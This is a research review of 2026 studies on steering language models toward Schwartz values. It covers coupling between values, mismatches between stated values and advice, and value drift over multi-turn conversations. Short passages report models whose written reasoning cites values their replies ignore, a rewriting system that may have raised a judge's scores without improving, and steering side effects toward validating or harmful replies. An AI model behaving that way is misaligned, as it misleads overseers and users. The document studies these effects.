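If a model's values were organised like people's, steering towards one value should raise its neighbours on the circle and lower the values opposite. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, tested something close to this. Their dataset has 29,568 items, each pairing a social situation with an action that supports or violates one of 56 specific values, which they group into Schwartz's ten. Four models rated the actions before and after steering. The researchers converted the ratings to scores from −1 to 1 and calculated two quantities:

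gain = average score on the target value after steering − average score before

coupling = √(sum of squared correlations between values' shifts) / √10

A value's shift is the change in its score on an item. If security and tradition shift most on the same items, their shifts are highly correlated and add to the coupling. Chen and Shen call the coupling a "tax" because it prevents the developer from changing one value alone. In the main test, they steered the models with two, four or eight examples in the prompt, towards security or away from power, hedonism or stimulation. The table gives the range across these four targets with eight examples.

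| Model | Gain | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.05 to 0.51 | 0.10 to 0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.14 to 0.09 | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.20 to 0.83 | 0.11 to 0.13 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.09 to 0.56 | 0.09 to 0.12 |

Chen and Shen emphasise that similar gains can come with different amounts of coupling. This is true between models, but within each model the coupling barely changes, even when one gain is ten times another. Coupling may therefore mostly reflect the model rather than the steering.

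The coupling is also weak. Coupling figures this low are possible only if the formula leaves out each value's correlation with itself. In that case, a coupling of 0.12 means a typical correlation of 0.04 between two different values. Unrelated numbers would produce correlations of that size by chance in a sample of about 600. The test set has roughly 900 items per value, so some of the pattern could be noise.

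A low coupling doesn't rule out large side effects. If steering towards security lowered self-direction by 0.3 on every item, the coupling wouldn't reflect the drop, because there would be no variation to correlate. Chen and Shen define another measure, the average shift in each value per unit of gain, which would show the drop, so developers should look at it first.

They also compared DPO with imitation training while teaching Qwen3-4B to give less weight to power. About a third of the way through training, DPO had reached a gain of 0.120 with a coupling of 0.126. By the end, the gain was 0.109 and the coupling 0.158, so the rest of training made the side effects worse without improving the target. Imitation training never reached a gain above 0.029.

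Conformity, tradition and security were often the most coupled values, whichever value the researchers were steering. These three are neighbours on the circle, and Chen and Shen see this as evidence that the models' values are organised like people's. But some of the strongest links were between values far apart on the circle. The table compares the circle's predictions with the side effects found in these studies.

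| Side effect | Does the circle predict it? |
|---|---|
| Conformity, tradition and security are often the most coupled values | Partly, since they are neighbours |
| Training on justice also brings out fairness | Yes, since both belong to universalism |
| Values on distant parts of the circle shift together | Only if one rises as the other falls |
| Replies become more validating whatever the target | No |
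| Universalism goes with more harmful replies about deception | No |

In VALUEFLOW, prompting for universalism weakened an instruction to reject benevolence, which also fits the circle. The circle is thus a reasonable first guess about which values will rise together. It doesn't include validation or toxicity, so a developer has to test for those separately.

### Stated values and the values in replies

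Chen and Shen asked models to rate actions, but users mostly ask for advice. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested whether the advice models give matches the values they say it should reflect. For each of 4,941 requests for guidance, a model said whether advice to the user should encourage, discourage or be neutral toward each of Schwartz's ten values. It then wrote two replies, one directly and one after four steps of written reasoning. Two other models judged which values each reply encouraged or discouraged.

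The researchers measured the match with an F1 score averaged over the three possible answers. The table gives results for about 500 of the requests.

| Model | Direct reply | Reply after reasoning | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

All four models did only slightly better than chance, and reasoning made the match worse for three of them. Rakshit and colleagues call reasoning "pseudo-deliberation" when it appeals to values that the reply doesn't follow. GPT-4o's reasoning often mentioned stimulation, power and achievement, but its replies didn't reflect them. Security and universalism were more likely to carry over into the reply.

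Reasoning has a smaller effect than the name suggests. On the full dataset, GPT-4o's replies differed from its stated values by the equivalent of 3.4 steps across the ten values when it replied directly and 3.6 when it reasoned first, where one step is the difference between "encourage" and "neutral". The scoring also counts any value missing from the reply as neutral. A model that lists six values to encourage therefore loses marks if its reply mentions only the three that matter most, even though that reply may be better. Similarly, considering achievement and then setting it aside is sometimes good reasoning.

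The low scores still show that a questionnaire is a poor substitute for reading a model's replies. A model could answer that it would encourage security, then help the user draft a resignation letter without asking about savings. Chen and Shen's results on ratings may therefore be weak evidence of how the same steering would change a model's advice.

Rakshit and colleagues also tried to close the gap between GPT-4o's stated values and its replies. A system of several models compared GPT-4o's direct reply with those values, planned corrections and rewrote the reply. Two rounds of this raised the match from 0.451 to 0.577. Correcting the reasoning instead, then generating a new reply from it, raised the match only from 0.432 to 0.444. For a developer, correcting the finished reply seems more useful than correcting the reasoning behind it.

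### Steering over ten turns

A steered assistant can match the target in one reply and miss it in later ones. *Model vs. User* tracked steered assistants over ten-turn conversations. The assistants were Qwen3-14B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and a fourth model, Gemma 4 31B, played the user. Self-direction conflicts with security in five of the scenarios, and universalism conflicts with power in the other five. One scenario is almost the same as the resignation example.

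The researchers used seven conditions. In one, nobody pushed for either value. In two, only the user pushed, once for each value. In the other four, both pushed, either for the same value or for opposite ones. They steered the assistant in four ways:

- **A prompt** told it to favour the value.
- **An adaptive prompt** added a reminder whenever another model judged that the last reply had drifted towards the opposite value.
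- **Activation steering** used the same strength throughout.
- **Adaptive activation steering** pushed less when the activity already pointed the right way. Its strength was α × sigmoid(−p), where p measures how far the activity points in the wanted direction. The sigmoid is always below 1, so this version never pushed as hard as the fixed one.

With three models, ten scenarios and five repetitions, this came to 2,850 conversations.

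To follow the values over time, the researchers trained a probe, a simple scoring function that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text:

s = Wh + b

Here h is the list of numbers at one layer after the model has read the conversation up to and including the latest reply, and s contains ten scores, one for each Schwartz value. The researchers fitted W and b to the labels in ValueNet, FULCRA and a dataset of arguments. The probe's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.84, depending on the model. This means that, given one text that promotes a value and one that doesn't, the probe scores the right one higher 82% to 84% of the time. They standardised the scores and subtracted one from the other:

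alignment = standardised score for self-direction − standardised score for security

Alignment is the reply's self-direction score minus its security score, both measured in standard deviations from the average. A reply one standard deviation above average on self-direction and half a standard deviation below average on security therefore has an alignment of 1.5. For the other pair, alignment is the universalism score minus the power score.

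Without steering, all three models favoured self-direction over security and universalism over power. When only the user pushed toward a value, the assistant's responses tended to shift the same way. Steering the assistant in the same direction usually added little, except when the researchers steered the larger Llama model by prompting.

When the user and the assistant pushed in opposite directions, the side that matched the model's original bias won in 39 of 48 cases. That side was sometimes the user and sometimes the assistant. The researchers conclude that a model's bias matters more than who is pushing.

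That conclusion depends on where zero lies. A case counted as a win for the bias if the average alignment was above zero, and zero is where both values are equally far from their averages in the probe's training texts. Suppose a model's alignment is 1.5 without steering, and steering cuts it to 0.3. This still counts as a win for the bias, although steering removed four fifths of the bias. The 39 cases show that steering seldom overturned a model's starting preference, but not that it had little effect. The cases also share three models and ten scenarios, so they amount to far fewer than 48 independent tests.

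### Prompts fade and activation steering can collapse

Drift is the alignment in the last turn minus the alignment in the first. The table shows the drift when the user and the assistant both pushed for security, against the models' bias. A positive number means the conversation drifted back towards self-direction. The number in brackets is a model judge's score for coherence, from 0 to 100.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
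|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | −0.09 (78.5) | 1.25 (92.8) | 0.89 (92.9) |
| Adaptive prompt | −0.39 (81.4) | 1.04 (93.1) | 0.92 (92.8) |
| Activation steering | −0.06 (25.0) | −0.48 (28.5) | −0.14 (79.3) |
| Adaptive activation steering | −0.86 (46.3) | −0.37 (74.1) | −0.14 (84.2) |
| No steering or pushing | −0.87 (83.5) | 0.33 (92.9) | 0.50 (93.1) |

When steered with prompts, the two Llama models drifted back towards self-direction even though the user was also asking for security. The text stayed fluent, so users and developers would have had no obvious sign of the drift. Reminders barely helped here, though they helped more when the target was power.

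Activation steering drifted back less, but it often badly degraded the text. Qwen and the smaller Llama model repeated the same phrases until they reached the length limit. For Qwen, the share of sentences that closely repeated earlier ones rose from 9% to 74%. Repetitive text gives nearly constant probe scores, so some of the apparent stability comes from the repetition.

The best evidence that activation steering can last comes from the other pair of values. When the user and the assistant both pushed for power, the two Llama models drifted by only −0.11 and −0.12 under adaptive steering, with coherence at about 93. With a prompt, they drifted 1.15 and 0.94 back towards universalism. But fixed activation steering of the smaller Llama model towards universalism, which it already favoured, reduced its coherence to about 24. Coherence can therefore collapse even when steering follows a model's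 existing bias, and a test in one direction can't show whether the opposite direction is safe.

When the smaller Llama model was steered more strongly towards security, its coherence fell from 90 at a strength of 3 to 29 at 4 and 12 at 5. Alignment hardly changed between strengths 4 and 5. Strengths between 3 and 4 might have worked better, but the researchers didn't test any.

Some of the fading happens even without steering. In one test, Qwen was prompted to favour self-direction while the user pushed for security. Its alignment started at 2.10, fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn and stayed there. The total drop averaged 1.96. With the same user and no steering, Qwen's alignment dropped by 1.18, so about 60% of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Qwen's first reply seems to exaggerate its values, so testing only one reply is especially misleading for that model.

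Values learned in training can also weaken during a conversation. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated the target values, added a neutral follow-up from the user and checked whether the model returned to its values. Models recovered better when their six values had similar internal representations (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions didn't clearly help. It may therefore be harder to keep a model to both self-direction and security than to both security and conformity, though the study didn't test Schwartz's values.

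### Judging steering with learned scores

The probe is also a learned value score, so it has the weaknesses of the data it learned from. Its scores for security had a rank correlation of about 0.76 with the labels, compared with 0.50 for self-direction and only 0.24 to 0.30 for power. The researchers didn't check the probe against human judgements of the conversations.

*Model vs. User* includes excerpts from three conversations between the larger Llama model and the user deciding whether to leave a stable job. All three begin with a balanced reply that leaves the decision to the user, but the probe gave these replies alignments of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.87. Later in one conversation, the assistant supported a part-time or contract role with the current employer, which would keep some of the security and add some freedom. This reply scored 1.38, strongly favoring self-direction. In another, a later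 reply in which the assistant was repeating "lack of lack of" scored 0.87, the same as that conversation's sensible first reply.

Three excerpts can't show how often such errors occur. Averaging over many conversations will remove random errors, but it won't help if the probe consistently scores compromises as self-direction. The alignment score also can't distinguish a rise in self-direction from a fall in security. The comparison between methods may be biased towards activation steering, because the researchers derived its directions from the same texts used to train the probe. To limit this problem, they had the unsteered model read each finished reply before applying the probe. But the directions could still have made the assistant write in whatever style the probe associates with a value.

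Other studies reuse their scorers in similar ways. Arora and colleagues used one language model both to choose the training examples and to count values in the results. When people checked the examples, they confirmed the target value 77% of the time on average, but only 38% of the time for empathy. Rakshit and colleagues used a single judge to guide the rewriting and to measure its success, so the system could have learned to raise the judge's scores without improving.

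Rakshit and colleagues ran a blind test in which human annotators saw the stated values and two replies. Excluding ties, they preferred the reply rewritten twice to the original 65% of the time. This supports the claim that rewriting helps, but it doesn't confirm the size of the gain the judge measured. The judge's agreement with people was moderate to good, with a kappa of about 0.62.

These doubts least affect the finding that the text collapses into repetition, since anyone reading it can see that. The finding that prompts lose their effect over a conversation is also fairly secure for the Llama models, because it appears for both pairs of values and subtracting the first turn's score from the last turn's cancels any constant bias in the probe. The count of 39 out of 48 is much weaker evidence, because moving the probe's zero point could change it.

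### Simulated users and smaller models

For ten turns, Gemma 4 followed its instructions to push for one value. A real user might change their mind, lose interest or mention a new fact that makes the other option more sensible, so the experiment can't show how quickly steering would fade with people. It does show that the other speaker in a conversation can change an assistant's values without any steering, so a developer can't judge a prompt from the first reply alone. Users also might not notice a change that the probe measures. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study of personalised replies, people noticed a much smaller difference than the automatic scores suggested.

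Most of the models in these studies were small, old or both. Choi and colleagues used a model from 2023, and none of the assistants in *Model vs. User* is nearly as capable as the strongest models of late 2026. The exact rates of toxicity, fading and collapse are unlikely to hold for those models. Collapse was milder in the larger Llama model than in the smaller one. The claim that reasoning weakens the link between stated values and replies looks especially uncertain, because Gemini 3 Flash, the newest of the four models, showed the opposite.

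The pattern of side effects may be more consistent across models. Liu and colleagues compared how their models represented the 66 values internally and found that the similarities between values in one model closely matched those in another, with an average correlation of 0.84. This held between the Olmo and Qwen families and between models with about 8 and 30 billion parameters. Those models cover a narrow range of sizes, and similar representations don't guarantee similar behaviour. But a developer who finds that training for one value changes another in a small model has good reason to look for the same side effect in a larger one.
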